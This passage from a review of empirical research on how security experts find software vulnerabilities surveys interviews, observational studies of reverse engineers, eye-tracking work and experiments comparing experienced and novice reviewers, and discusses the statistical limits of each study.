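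Happe and Cito's interviewees overwhelmingly recommended moving from black-box to white-box tests, because testers who get information from the client save time and money and can cover more of the system. In practice they usually ask for something in between, such as login details or a description of the system's architecture, since a full review of the source code costs too much. They also ask clients to switch off defences that would only slow the test down, because a real attacker with more time would eventually get past those defences.

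But these testers want documents and accounts, and they leave after a week or two, so they have much less contact with the developers than someone who shares an office with them. A tester can read a diagram of the shop's systems without adopting the programmers' beliefs about their customers. The two findings are consistent if information helps testers and sharing the developers' habits of thought hurts them, although interviews alone can't establish this. The interviewees also wanted access partly for their own convenience, since they are paid by the day on a fixed budget. Experiments that vary the access are needed to show whether testers with more of it find more vulnerabilities.

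### Bug reporters, problem solvers and red teams

For *Discovering Vulnerabilities In The Wild*, Fang (2014) surveyed people whose reports had appeared in SecurityFocus, a public collection of vulnerabilities, and received 127 responses. Fang chose three common types of flaw: buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there; SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert database commands into ordinary input; and cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker's code run in another visitor's browser.

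People who reported the same type of flaw used similar methods, which differed from those used for other types. This counts against the idea of a single expert method that works on everything. In a separate paper on buffer overflows, Fang and Hafiz found that most people who reported them used fuzzing, usually with tools they had put together themselves. Fuzzing suits these flaws because a buffer overflow often crashes the program, which a fuzzer can detect. Everyone who answered the survey had succeeded at least once, so it can't show whether unsuccessful people used different methods or tools.

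Fang also asked what reporters did with the vulnerabilities they found. Most, especially the experienced ones, preferred to publish everything without working with the software company. They expected publicity to force a fix, but flaws that nobody had reported to the company were less likely to be fixed.

Michał Zalewski, a researcher at Google, also asked how people find flaws and who finds them. SecurityWeek's *Many High-Impact Flaws Discovered Using Fuzzers* reports his first results, which showed that much public vulnerability research involves fuzzing tools. Only one of Happe and Cito's twelve testers had mentioned hunting with a fuzzer. People who publish flaws in widely used programs can leave a fuzzer running for weeks, which a tester with five days can't do. The answer to how experts find vulnerabilities therefore depends heavily on which experts the researcher asks and what they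 are paid to produce.

Kropko (2015), in *Researcher studies the hacker mind*, describes Summers's dissertation at Case Western Reserve University on hackers' mental models and patterns of thought. Summers and colleagues also interviewed 18 hackers about how they solve problems. Votipka, summarising that work, stresses hackers' tolerance for ambiguity, because they look for flaws that may not exist in systems they didn't design. To cope, they talk problems over with others or draw the system on a whiteboard. The testers in Happe and Cito's study faced the same uncertainty when they couldn't tell whether an error message meant a vulnerability, a working defence or a harmless bug.

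Happe and Cito found the dissertation too general for their purposes. It describes hackers as curious, highly motivated and fond of mental models, but doesn't analyse how they find and choose vulnerabilities. Many good programmers and scientists are also curious and tolerate ambiguity. To show that these traits make someone good at finding flaws, a researcher would have to compare hackers with similar people who are bad at it.

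Some companies employ attackers full time. *A Case Study of Software Security Red Teams at Microsoft* (Smith, Theisen and Barik, 2020) reports interviews with 17 people on five of Microsoft's red teams. The engineers came from varied backgrounds, had specialities but changed tasks quickly, and imitated hostile attackers closely within reasonable limits. They also wrote, maintained and distributed their own software differently from ordinary software engineers. Craig Nelson, who heads Microsoft's red team, gave a similar description on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2025), saying that his team has to emulate many styles of attacker because the company's attack surface is so large.

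An auditor considers what the shop's programmer took for granted, whereas a red team imitating a particular attacker considers what that kind of criminal would try and whether the company's defenders would notice. Happe and Cito's red-teamers also learn how the target company works, then hide their attacks in its normal traffic. This requires reasoning about people's beliefs, but mostly not those of the people who wrote the code, so it provides little evidence for or against the claim about developers' assumptions. Happe and Cito also caution that Smith and colleagues recruited only inside one very large company, whose practices may be unlike those of the small firms that make up much of the economy.

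### Tools, and what experts struggle to explain

Most of these interviews took place before language models became part of security work. Happe and Cito mention only that researchers had recently begun to explore such models, with promising early results. Their interviewees liked small tools that do one job and were sceptical of any product that promised to do everything. One joked about wanting a button that would magically produce a finished report. They had in mind the scanners of the time, which send known attack patterns to a website and look for known responses, so their scepticism is not evidence about newer tools.

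The interviewees' list of tasks they still did by hand is more useful. Checking access controls came near the top. Happe and Cito explain that a tool would have to find the operations worth testing, generate the requests and then decide whether each returned page contained something the user wasn't allowed to see. They call that last judgement highly context-dependent. Interviewees also complained about testing APIs, which requires a sensible sequence of requests, while the documentation usually describes each request separately. Both tasks require knowing what the system is for.

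Interviewees said that red teams avoid fully automated tools for tricking people because they fear detection and have ethical qualms about using them. Happe and Cito still saw an opportunity for machine learning in phishing (tricking people with fake messages), since it could tailor each message to its recipient. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) compares their suggestion with a survey by Mirsky and colleagues, whose respondents in universities and industry considered impersonation the greatest threat from AI. The review concludes that this prediction has come true, along with others about gathering information and developing attacks. However, the experts' forecasts were mostly about writing convincing messages, which is a very different skill from finding flaws in software, such as a refund function that trusts the wrong price.

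Testers often can't explain how they notice such things. Bugcrowd's *Experience vs methodology*, from a company that runs bounty programmes, describes conversations with well over 200 hackers since 2012. When asked how they start a job, the hackers kept saying that they used the application and "kind of knew where to look". They struggled to explain how they knew, and none claimed to have followed a testing guide. Van den Hout's research on penetration testing, which Happe and Cito cite, similarly found that only one of the published methods he reviewed was widely used, and that testers ignored its advice to work in a structured way.

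An answer like "I kind of knew" fits the claim about past bugs well, because people often recognise a familiar pattern without being able to say how. But it would also fit an expert who had reasoned through a developer's assumption so many times that the reasoning had become automatic. Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker 2026* (2026) credits hackers with both pattern recognition and systems thinking, and doesn't separate them. Votipka used hierarchical task analysis to get past such vague answers. Even so, a hacker who doesn't know what caught her eye can only offer a plausible guess, and the interviewer can't check it without seeing the code she was looking at.

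## Observation of experts at work on programs

*An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 16 reverse engineers, who shared their screens so that the researchers could see the code they were talking about. Eleven hunted vulnerabilities, four analysed malware (malicious software) and one did both, and all had at least three years' experience. The researchers were somewhat surprised to see the same process in both lines of work. The groups differed mainly in what they looked for, with vulnerability hunters watching how a program manages memory and malware analysts watching how it uses the network.

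### From overview to experiment

People who reverse-engineer a program start with an overview because they usually don't know how its author organised it. By contrast, a programmer fixing a bug at work has an error message to start from and can often ask the original developers. None of the 16 participants knew beforehand where anything was in the code. Fifteen began by listing the program's strings (pieces of text stored inside it) and its calls to library functions (ready-made code for tasks such as opening files or contacting a server). Seven ran the program to see what it did. One of them started a commercial program and saw a pop-up saying that the free version had limited features. The program had nowhere to enter a licence code, so he guessed that it checked the licence over the internet. He then searched the code for the pop-up's text, expecting to find the check nearby.

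The overview gives the experts a short list of promising functions. In the next stage, sub-component scanning, they skim these functions for familiar signs, such as library calls, strings, unusual constants and the arrangement of branches. One participant, studying a router's firmware, noticed code that compared a single value with a series of constants. He inferred that the code checked which product it was running on, because he had seen manufacturers write one program for several models. Scanning produces specific questions and guesses.

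They test those guesses through focused experimentation. Thirteen participants ran the code under chosen conditions to see whether it behaved as they expected, and most of them used a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and shows what is in its memory. Eight rewrote part of the program based on what they thought it did, then compared its output with the original's. Five looked for a public version of the same code to compare. One thought he had recognised the published encryption method Blowfish in a piece of malware, so he ran the malware and an open-source copy of Blowfish on a file of zeros to learn whether the malware's author had changed the method. Six varied the program's inputs by hand, but only one automated this, and he waited until he understood the inputs well.

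Nine participants sometimes read code line by line because it was short or would have taken too much setup to run. The researchers never saw anyone read more than 50 lines this way.

Scanning and experimentation form a loop. If an experiment shows that a function encrypts data, the reverse engineer learns a little more about the functions that call it, which suggests new questions.

### A variable that might never be written

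One participant was examining a system program. Its main function set aside memory for a value, *x*, called a second function that was supposed to fill in *x*, then read the result. He wanted to know whether the second function could finish without writing *x*, because the main function might then read whatever an earlier operation had left in that memory.

The second function had four possible paths. He worked backwards from the end of each and dropped any path that wrote *x*, which ruled out two. The other two never wrote *x*, so they could have led to a vulnerability. But the main function stops immediately if the second function returns −1. He traced the return value along the two remaining paths and found that it was −1 on both, so the main function could never read an unwritten *x* and the program had no vulnerability there.

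He was testing the invariant that the second function has always written *x* before the main function reads it, though he didn't use the word "invariant". Only two facts about each path mattered, so he could ignore everything else the function did. This is much closer to the smart contract auditors' method than anything in the interviews with hackers and penetration testers. It was not the usual approach, though. Four of the 16 participants examined whether a program could really take a particular path.

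He might not have mentioned this search in an interview, because it was unsuccessful. By watching his screen, the researchers could see how he chose the question and why he gave up on it.

### Beacons and recognition

Reverse engineers can skim because they recognise beacons, familiar patterns that suggest what code does. One malware analyst saw the names of several well-known websites, followed by calls that open a network connection and a check on the result. He concluded that the malware was testing whether the computer was online, because he had usually seen this combination used for that purpose. Another participant was reading a short function that filled a list with the numbers 0 to 51, which made him think of a deck of cards. He saw a variable called "hold", a poker term, and stopped analysing the function because he already knew enough.

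Programmers who read ordinary source code also use beacons, and earlier research found that they struggle when the code lacks meaningful names. Reverse engineers often have few names to work with, so they also learn to read the arrangement of branches and the patterns left by compilers, the tools that translate source code into machine instructions.

Votipka had suggested after the 2018 interviews that security experts might follow the recognition-primed decision model, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed from research on firefighters. In Klein's account, an experienced fire commander recognises the kind of fire from earlier ones, so she knows what to expect and what usually works. She imagines doing that and goes ahead if she sees no problem. Otherwise, she adapts the plan or considers another. She takes the first workable option, even if a better one exists, rather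 than listing the possible actions and comparing them.

Fourteen of the reverse engineers used past experience to decide where to look first, and fifteen formed guesses about the program or its weaknesses by noticing a resemblance to something they had seen before. When nothing looked familiar, they used crude rules. One said she goes to the largest function because it is probably interesting.

The model also explains how experts might use their knowledge of past bugs. An expert remembers a bug along with the circumstances in which it occurred, so similar code brings it to mind without her having to go through a list. One participant saw that a router's web server had a function with "ipc" in its name, short for inter-process communication. He knew that router programs often pass messages to one another, and realised that anything able to send such a message might be able to attack the server.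 If expertise works like this, reading bug reports should help hackers, and they might well find it hard to say how they knew where to look.

Experts also remember code that had nothing wrong with it. One participant's decompiler, a tool that turns machine instructions back into something like source code, sometimes shows him an endless loop that makes no sense. He assumes that the tool has made a mistake, because programmers seldom do anything very odd. He is reasoning about the developer from general knowledge of what developers do. In the licence check example, the participant similarly guessed where a programmer would naturally have put the check. These observations are good evidence that experts use developers' habits to find their way around a program, but they provide less evidence about whether experts look for developers' mistaken beliefs. The nearest example is a participant who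 learned that Google's security researchers had found flaws in a system and that the developers had added checks in response. He read those checks line by line, looking for something that they failed to cover.

The evidence for the recognition model is weaker than the fit suggests. Klein helped devise the Critical Decision Method, and Votipka and colleagues decided beforehand to ask about beacons and hypotheses because earlier research had found them important. Participants asked why a pattern stood out will often say they have seen it before, whether or not that is why they noticed it. The researchers also didn't observe any beginners, so they can't say whether experts recognise more things than beginners do or just more useful ones.

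Hindsight adds to the problem. The interviewer also asked participants to choose an interesting program, so dull jobs and outright failures probably seldom appeared. The deck of cards comes from one of the three exercise programs. An exercise writer wants people to solve the exercise, and may leave more helpful clues than a commercial developer would.

### Thinking aloud on an unfamiliar program

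In *Eliciting a Sensemaking Process from Verbal Protocols of Reverse Engineers*, Bryant, Mills and colleagues (2012) tried to avoid hindsight by having four volunteers from a US Air Force base think aloud while they worked on an exercise program. The program, Angler, asks for a name and a serial number and reports whether they match. Participants had to work out the rule and then describe a program that would generate valid numbers. The experimenter told them to say what they were thinking without explaining it, and demonstrated this with an imaginary coffee-making task. He then sat out of sight and spoke only to remind them to keep talking, so he had much less opportunity to suggest ideas to them than an interviewer who asks about beacons.

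The researchers lost one participant's recording, and another participant didn't know the tools well enough to make sense of the program. They divided the speech of the remaining two into 592 segments and labelled each as one of seven activities: setting a goal, planning, carrying out the plan, noticing something, interpreting it, updating one's knowledge, and forming a hypothesis.

They then measured how strongly each activity was linked to the next. For a move from activity *A* to activity *B*, they averaged two proportions:

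- the share of all moves out of *A* that went to *B*
- the share of all moves into *B* that came from *A*

The average across all pairs was 0.14, and the researchers treated 0.23 or more as significant. The move from a hypothesis to a new goal scored 0.23 for one participant and 0.25 for the other, as one would expect from people who guess something and then set out to check it. The move from new knowledge to a hypothesis scored 0.29 for one and 0.16 for the other, so even two people on the same program didn't share every step. Bryant and colleagues accept that they can't generalise from two participants.

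They also noticed that participants got stuck when they didn't form a hypothesis. Without one, participants had nothing particular to look for and went back to browsing the code. This suggests that hypotheses direct the search, although a person who understands little of a program will also find it hard to form any.

Bryant's dissertation, *Understanding How Reverse Engineers Make Sense of Programs from Assembly Language Representations* (2012), uses another exercise to work out what background knowledge contributes. The task was to stop a program from showing its opening screen by finding the instruction that displayed it. Someone who knows the name of the Windows function that displays a window can look it up in a list of the program's calls. Someone who knows only that such a function must exist can try every function with "window", "screen" or "dialog" in its name. A beginner who knows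 neither can run the program one instruction at a time until the screen appears. All three can succeed, but the beginner takes far longer. If so, knowing past bugs would make an expert faster but wouldn't necessarily let her find anything a patient beginner couldn't. Bryant compared these approaches by reasoning and didn't time people using them.

Bryant also recorded one person thinking aloud on this exercise. The labels on the recording include 111 references to individual actions but only 14 to goals and 4 to strategy. Bryant thinks this may be because he had told the participant not to explain his thoughts. Asking for explanations risks leading participants, but without them the researcher learns much more about an expert's actions than about the reasons for them.

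A compromise is to watch people work on a current problem of their own. For *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (2026), developers shared their screens while they tried to fix bugs from their own work. They thought aloud and treated the researcher as a new team member who could ask questions. None said that talking had greatly affected their performance. An observer would see only part of a reverse engineering job that lasts weeks, but neither the observer nor the expert would know the outcome in advance. Confidentiality would be a harder problem. One of these developers allowed only an audio recording, and people who test clients' software are likely to be more restricted.

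### Professional teams against protected code

*How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, 2017) studied teams of professional testers trying to defeat software protections. Three security companies had built applications with protections designed to hinder reverse engineering, and they asked the testers to break them. The testers didn't want anyone recording their work and agreed only to write a report at the end. The researchers asked them to cover certain topics, such as obstacles and decisions. Seven people then independently made 459 annotations on the reports, which the researchers combined into models of how the teams worked.

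The teams formed hypotheses about a protection by analysing the program and using what they knew about how such protections usually work. The reason an attack failed often gave them a new idea. To check a hypothesis, they sometimes wrote and studied a small program with the same kind of protection, much as eight of Votipka's participants rewrote parts of a program. They kept estimating how much effort each approach would take, and preferred getting around a protection to removing it.

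The teams compared approaches and often rejected ones that would have worked because they required too much work. This doesn't fit Klein's fire commander very well, since a commander has to act at once, whereas a hired team has time to consider whether an approach is worth a week of work. Security experts may therefore notice things by recognition but deliberate more when choosing between plans that take a lot of work.

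The reports also include an example of a mistaken assumption. Ceccato and colleagues observe that people who design protections often hide an application's own code but overlook the ready-made libraries it uses. A hacker who recognises a library can infer what the code around it is for. It is unclear whether the teams had the designers' assumption in mind or just used whatever they recognised.

The models depend heavily on one report, about a media player, which supplied 279 of the 459 annotations. The player had about 6,500 lines of code, by far the fewest of the three applications, while the largest had about 338,000. None of the teams said how they had divided their time. They were also trying to defeat deliberately built barriers, whereas an auditor usually looks for flaws that the developer didn't know about.

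### Malware analysts and known cases

*An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* (Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews rather than observation, but its results help to show which parts of the observed process are general. The researchers interviewed 21 malware analysts at 18 companies and identified five common workflows. An analyst's workflow depended mainly on the purpose of the analysis. Someone who only has to block a malicious file needs far less information than someone who tracks a criminal group's methods over several years.

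Votipka's participants mostly read code first and ran it later. Most of the malware analysts ran a sample early, after at most a quick look at its strings, and read the code in detail if running it revealed too little. Malware authors often encrypt their code, and several analysts find it easier to run a sample and let it decrypt itself than to work out the encryption. The analysts also have less time for each program. Most examine between 5 and 20 samples a week, while some of Votipka's participants had spent weeks on one program. The order of reading and running therefore seems to depend on the job rather than on expertise itself.

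The analysts keep much of their knowledge of past cases in software. Automated tools compare each new sample with known malware, and analysts commonly put variants of known families at the back of the queue. Ten of them give priority to newer samples. The analysts use past cases mainly to decide what to skip, whereas vulnerability hunters look more closely at code that resembles an old bug.

### Where reviewers look

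Eye-tracking records attention without relying on what people say. A device measures where a person looks on a screen, and researchers count fixations, which are pauses of the eye on one spot. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) defines a fixation as a pause of more than 200 milliseconds. In *Improving Industrial Cybersecurity Training* (Correia, Pinto-Albuquerque and colleagues, 2024), twelve security professionals with 3 to 25 years' experience reviewed five short pieces of C++ code, each containing a common type of vulnerability. The researchers ordered the pieces from what they considered the easiest to the hardest.

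| Vulnerability, from supposedly easiest to hardest | Reviewers who found it (of 12) | Average time to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing outside the allotted memory | 2 | 205 seconds |
| Buffer overflow | 6 | 168 seconds |
| Failing to check input properly | 5 | 137 seconds |
| SQL injection | 12 | 91 seconds |
| Cross-site scripting | 10 | 189 seconds |

The reviewers did worst on the piece of code that was supposed to be easiest and best on the two that were supposed to be hardest. Correia and colleagues think this is because security professionals discuss SQL injection and cross-site scripting so often that reviewers know the patterns well. This supports the claim about past bugs, and the reversal is too large to dismiss easily. However, the researchers didn't ask reviewers which types of vulnerability they had seen before, and the pieces of code differed in other ways. Reviewers also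 had more practice by the time they reached the later pieces.

Years of experience had almost no correlation (0.08) with the number of vulnerabilities found. A long career may add little if it doesn't include work on the right kinds of bug. But twelve people are too few to settle this, because in a group that size a correlation has to reach about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

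The same problem affects the eye-tracking results. Reviewers who found more vulnerabilities spent less time looking at the vulnerable lines, with a correlation of about −0.5. Yet the researchers concluded from heatmaps, which show where people looked longest, that successful reviewers spent considerably more time on those lines. Both could be true if successful reviewers finished sooner but gave the vulnerable lines a larger share of their time, but the researchers don't say whether this happened. Their example heatmaps compare people who found the SQL injection with people who didn't, although by their own count everyone found it. The claim that successful reviewers read with more focus therefore needs better evidence.

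Correia and colleagues also found no reading order that led to better results, although *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) reports that earlier research consistently found that expert programmers read code less linearly than novices. Gaze data is hard to interpret because a reviewer may stare at a line when she has found the flaw or when she can't understand it. Researchers therefore often combine it with interviews, which brings back some of the difficulties that eye tracking was meant to avoid.

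A simpler way to follow an expert's attention is to log which functions she opens. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) uses such logs from an earlier study in which people reverse-engineered two small exercise programs. People repeatedly returned to the same functions and followed the connections between them, which fits the loop of scanning and experimentation. But when the researchers gave the same programs to AI agents, the strongest agents understood them about as well as the best people did and rarely went back to code they had already read. Some of this rereading may therefore make up for the limits of human memory. One of Votipka's participants thought he could keep about two operations in his head and said he would probably write down anything longer.

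## Experiments that give many people the same code

Watching experts shows how they work, but not whether their methods make them better than other people. To find that out, researchers have to give the same code to people of different ability and compare the results. Several groups have done this, and their results don't fit neatly with the interviews, in which hackers and penetration testers almost unanimously said that experience guides them.

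### Skipping code or understanding it faster

Experts might finish sooner because they skip irrelevant code or because they work through the relevant code faster. In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) expected skipping to be the main skill, by analogy with chess masters, who consider only a few good moves out of a vast number.

They built a website that works like a disassembler, a tool that displays a program's machine instructions as readable text. Disassemblers divide each function into basic blocks, short runs of instructions with no branches in the middle. The website blurred every block except the one under the mouse pointer, so the log of pointer movements recorded what each person could read at any moment. Reverse engineers in different countries could take part remotely and stop for breaks, which would have been difficult with eye-tracking equipment. Of the 95 people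 who responded, 72 completed both exercises, spending 16,325 minutes in total.

Each exercise was a small program that prints a success message when it receives the right input, and participants had to describe that input. One was a server that prints the message when a third client connects. The other handles lists of numbers and prints the message when the user asks it to check a sorted list of at least four entries. Participants could read the programs' instructions but couldn't run the programs, and the researchers had included functions unrelated to the answer.

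Experts did skip more. The two programs had 155 blocks in total, 94 of them on the path to the solution. The median expert never looked at 24 of the blocks, while the median novice skipped 6. Experts also dismissed about 22% of the blocks after one glance of under two seconds, compared with 7% for novices.

But skipping unnecessary code explains little of the difference in time. On the list program, experts spent 8.3% of their time on the irrelevant functions and novices spent 8.6%. The median times for each function add up to about 57 minutes for experts and 210 for novices, and the irrelevant functions account for only 13 minutes of that 153-minute gap. Experts got through each of the relevant functions 2.7 to 4.8 times as fast. A few blocks inside the relevant functions were also unnecessary, so skipping probably saved somewhat more than 13 minutes, but most of the gap must come from understanding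 the necessary code sooner.

This speed doesn't seem to come from reading instructions faster. The number of instructions in a block poorly predicted how long people spent on it. Novices got stuck on 20 blocks that gave experts little trouble, and 16 of these had fewer than six instructions. Many used an uncommon instruction or required the reader to keep track of how the program had arranged its data in memory. Novices also took 4.8 times as long as experts on a function that only checks whether the user typed whole numbers. Mantovani and colleagues think experts recognise such a function because they often meet similar ones. This supports what Votipka's reverse engineers said about beacons, and it's more convincing than those engineers' own explanations because nobody asked these participants what they had recognised.

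Novices also kept going back. They made 4,326 visits to blocks on average, and experts made 1,368.

The comparison between experts and novices is partly circular, though. Mantovani and colleagues counted everyone who took less than 172 minutes as an expert. That was the time of the slowest person who claimed to reverse-engineer programs often or usually. Experts were therefore faster by definition, which accounts for part of the finding that novices took 3.7 times as long. A fairer comparison groups people only by how often they said beforehand that they do this work. From the lowest answer on the four-point scale to the highest, the average times were 301, 233, 86 and 40 minutes, with three people in the last group. Frequent practice therefore goes with speed in this comparison too, although the exercises imitated hacking contests and the researchers had recruited members of leading contest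 teams.

The results also complicate the advice to begin with an overview. Earlier research on ordinary source code found that programmers look at 70% of the code in the first 30% of their time. Only 36% of the experts did this, compared with 69% of the novices, and the five fastest experts didn't survey the code at all. Votipka's reverse engineers almost always began with an overview, but their programs were much larger than these exercises, which came from 146 and 207 lines of source code. Mantovani and colleagues acknowledge that the blurring also makes a quick look around harder.

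Nobody in this experiment looked for a vulnerability, so it measures only how fast people understand a program. Studies of decompiling by hand don't test vulnerability finding either. *Decomperson* (2022) examined how people decompile because earlier studies of reverse engineers were small and often depended on subjective measures. Decompiling can be measured objectively, since a researcher can compile the reconstruction and compare it with the original program. But someone could reconstruct the shop's refund function perfectly without noticing that it refunds too much.

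### Reviewers looking for known flaws

Experiments on code review come closer to an audit. Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three types: SQL injection, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site without the visitor's knowledge. Nobody found all the confirmed vulnerabilities, and more experienced reviewers weren't necessarily more accurate or effective.

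In a group of 30, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage from experience.

Edmundson and colleagues also found that reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities tended to report more false ones. A reviewer can evidently find more flaws partly by reporting anything that looks suspicious, so the number of flaws found reflects willingness to report as well as skill. In a real audit, someone would have to check each report.

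Sharma, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Mixed-Methods Study of Security Practices of Smart Contract Developers*, got a result that looks quite different. They asked 29 developers to find vulnerabilities in one of two short smart contracts, giving each developer 25 minutes. Each contract had two vulnerabilities, one better known than the other. Participants shared their screens and could use any tool or website. One of the vulnerabilities was re-entrancy, in which a contract sends out money before updating its records, so the recipient can request money again while the contract still shows the old balance. The researchers then gave 171 people an online survey that included a shorter review with one vulnerability.

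| Years of developing smart contracts | Found at least one of two vulnerabilities, with screen sharing | Found the vulnerability in the online survey |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| More than 1, up to 3 | 7 of 10 (70%) | 8 of 44 (18%) |
| More than 3 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 26 of 114 (23%) |

In both columns, people with more experience did better. Sharma and colleagues report no statistically significant difference, but they don't say which groups they compared. Their result is easy to believe for the survey. In the screen-sharing sessions, however, a gap at least as large as the one between the least and most experienced developers would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups. Beginners are therefore probably worse at this. The difference between the middle group and the most experienced one is tiny and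 could easily be chance.

The boundaries between the groups are somewhat arbitrary, since Sharma and colleagues took them from job advertisements. An earlier version of the paper, *Exploring Security Practices of Smart Contract Developers* (2022), divided the same number of people into 10 with less than a year's experience and 19 with two to five years. The published version reports that the pattern held with several other boundaries.

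The recordings suggest what the beginners lacked. One developer with three years' experience set up the contract so he could compile it, then compared it with a widely used public contract of the same kind, without assuming that the public one was right. He noticed that the order of two steps in the withdrawal function mattered, suspected re-entrancy, and ran a static analysis tool to confirm it. He found both vulnerabilities. A developer with less than a year's experience reviewed the same contract and thought early on that there might be a bug. He spent much of his time searching for explanations of how such contracts work, eventually found the same public contract, and concluded that he saw no very critical issues.

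Both men had the reference code in front of them, but only one knew which differences to worry about. This fits the claim about past bugs, although a beginner still learning how contracts work also has less time to look for anything. Tools didn't make up for the lack of knowledge, as several participants who ran security tools still missed vulnerabilities. Four of the 29 participants reported vulnerabilities that didn't exist, and they tended to be less experienced.

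Edmundson's and Sharma's results may be compatible. If experience helps most in the first year or so and makes little difference after that, a study of people mostly past that stage will find no effect, while a study with ten beginners will find one. Experience didn't make developers reliable, though, since only 8 of the 29 found both vulnerabilities in their contract.

### Reminding reviewers to think about security

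Some reviewers know about a type of flaw but aren't thinking about it. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, most of whom had at least three years' professional experience and worked on software where security matters. When the survey asked which issues they focus on in code review, only 9 mentioned security. When it then brought up security, 111 said they always consider it.

Some of the 111 may have been giving the answer they thought they should, but experiments suggest that a reminder does change what people notice. In an earlier experiment by Braz and others, developers reviewed code that failed to check its input properly, a very common flaw. Many who had missed it found it after the researchers warned them that it was there, but another 60 still couldn't. Those who found it after the warning already had the knowledge but weren't using it, while those who still missed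 it probably lacked the knowledge or couldn't apply it to this code.

*Less is More* (2022) reports an experiment on whether a checklist adds anything to such a reminder. Developers told to look for security issues found more vulnerabilities. Also giving them a checklist brought no further improvement, even when it was written for the specific code change under review. This was surprising because earlier research on formal code inspections had found that checklists help reviewers find more problems.

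All of Happe and Cito's web testers used checklists, and the experiment doesn't show that checklists are useless for their work. A developer reviewing a single change can probably keep the whole task in mind, but a penetration tester has to cover an entire website in a week. A checklist can remind her to test the password reset page, though it may not help her see what is wrong with it.

What participants are told matters when comparing experiments. A professional auditor is already thinking about security, so a reminder would help her little. Experiments that hide their purpose measure whether people notice a vulnerability while thinking about something else, which is different from an auditor's skill.

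### Blind spots

That was the purpose of *Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots* (Ivory, Towse and colleagues, 2026). In this research, a blind spot is a place where a function doesn't behave as the programmer expects, so people reading the code overlook the problem. This is closely related to the claim about developers' assumptions, because a reviewer who makes the same assumption as the programmer will miss the flaw.

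Ivory and colleagues recruited 37 freelance Python programmers for what they described as a study of code comprehension. Each programmer read eight short pieces of code and answered questions about what the code would do. Six of the pieces contained a vulnerability. One of these checked something at one moment and relied on it later, the same weakness the Michigan students had found.

The odds of a correct answer were about 3.5 times lower when the code contained a vulnerability. Earlier experiments in Java and Python had found the same effect. Neither programming experience nor knowledge of security predicted how many puzzles people solved. Ivory and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data. The factors favoured no effect by about 11 to 1 for programming experience and by more than 100 to 1 for security knowledge.

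The researchers had hoped that psychology would explain the differences between people. According to dual processing theory, people make most decisions quickly and intuitively, and reason slowly and deliberately only when something prompts them to. Programmers who tend to deliberate should therefore notice more blind spots. They measured this tendency with questionnaires on decision-making style and a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. None of these measures significantly predicted who noticed the vulnerabilities.

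The test scores raise a bigger problem. In the original study of the three-question version, 17% of people got every question right, but 78% of the freelancers did. Ivory and colleagues suspect that some freelancers had asked ChatGPT, which answered six of the seven questions correctly when the researchers tried it. They say this makes the cognitive results unreliable, but anyone who asked a language model the test questions could also have asked it about the code. If many did, novices and experienced freelancers could have submitted much the same answers, and the absence of any effect of experience would mean very little.

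From 126 applicants, Ivory and colleagues accepted only people with at least a year of Python experience, and they didn't set out to recruit security specialists. Their results suggest that ordinary programmers don't learn to notice vulnerabilities just by programming for longer, but provide little evidence about people who have spent those years looking for vulnerabilities.

### Many programs briefly or two programs in depth

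Skill also depends on how a team divides its work. Nosco, Marrero and colleagues (2020), in *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, thought hackers tend to spend far too long on one program before they have any sign that it contains bugs. They compared this depth-first strategy with a breadth-first one, in which people do the minimum needed to start a fuzzer on one program, then move on to the next.

Most of that minimum consists of writing a harness, a small program that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to the part of the target under test. Under the breadth-first strategy, beginners give up when a harness looks difficult, write down what they have learned and pass the program to someone more experienced. Experts therefore work on problems that beginners have already tried and failed to solve.

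Twelve people from US Cyber Command were split into two balanced teams of six. Team A worked in depth for four days, then in breadth for four, and Team B did the reverse. All the software came from a four-year-old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. A team working in depth worked on two programs that accept network connections by default, while a team working in breadth could choose from about 1,000 others. The researchers then ran every harness three times for 24 hours, because fuzzers generate inputs partly at random and may find different bugs each time.

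| Team and strategy | Harnesses written | Bugs found in each of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Team A, depth (first week) | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Team A, breadth (second week) | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| Team B, breadth (first week) | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| Team B, depth (second week) | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

Both teams wrote about five times as many harnesses when they worked in breadth, and each harness found just over twice as many bugs. They therefore found more bugs both because they tested more programs and because those programs were easier to break.

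Nosco and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the results and gives the probability that chance alone would put one group so far ahead. They required a probability below 0.02. Comparing the strategies gave 0.038 within Team A and 0.032 within Team B, and comparing the teams in the first week also gave 0.032. None of these passed, and none could have with three runs on each side. There are 20 ways to choose which three of six results are the lowest, so even if every breadth run beats every depth run, as happened here, the exact probability is 1 in 20. When they combined both teams, the probability fell to 0.002.

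That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the six runs on each side came from only two teams. Running the same harness three times shows how much the fuzzer's results depend on luck, but it doesn't show whether a third team would also do better in breadth. The best evidence that it would is that both teams did better in breadth by a wide margin, though they worked in opposite orders.

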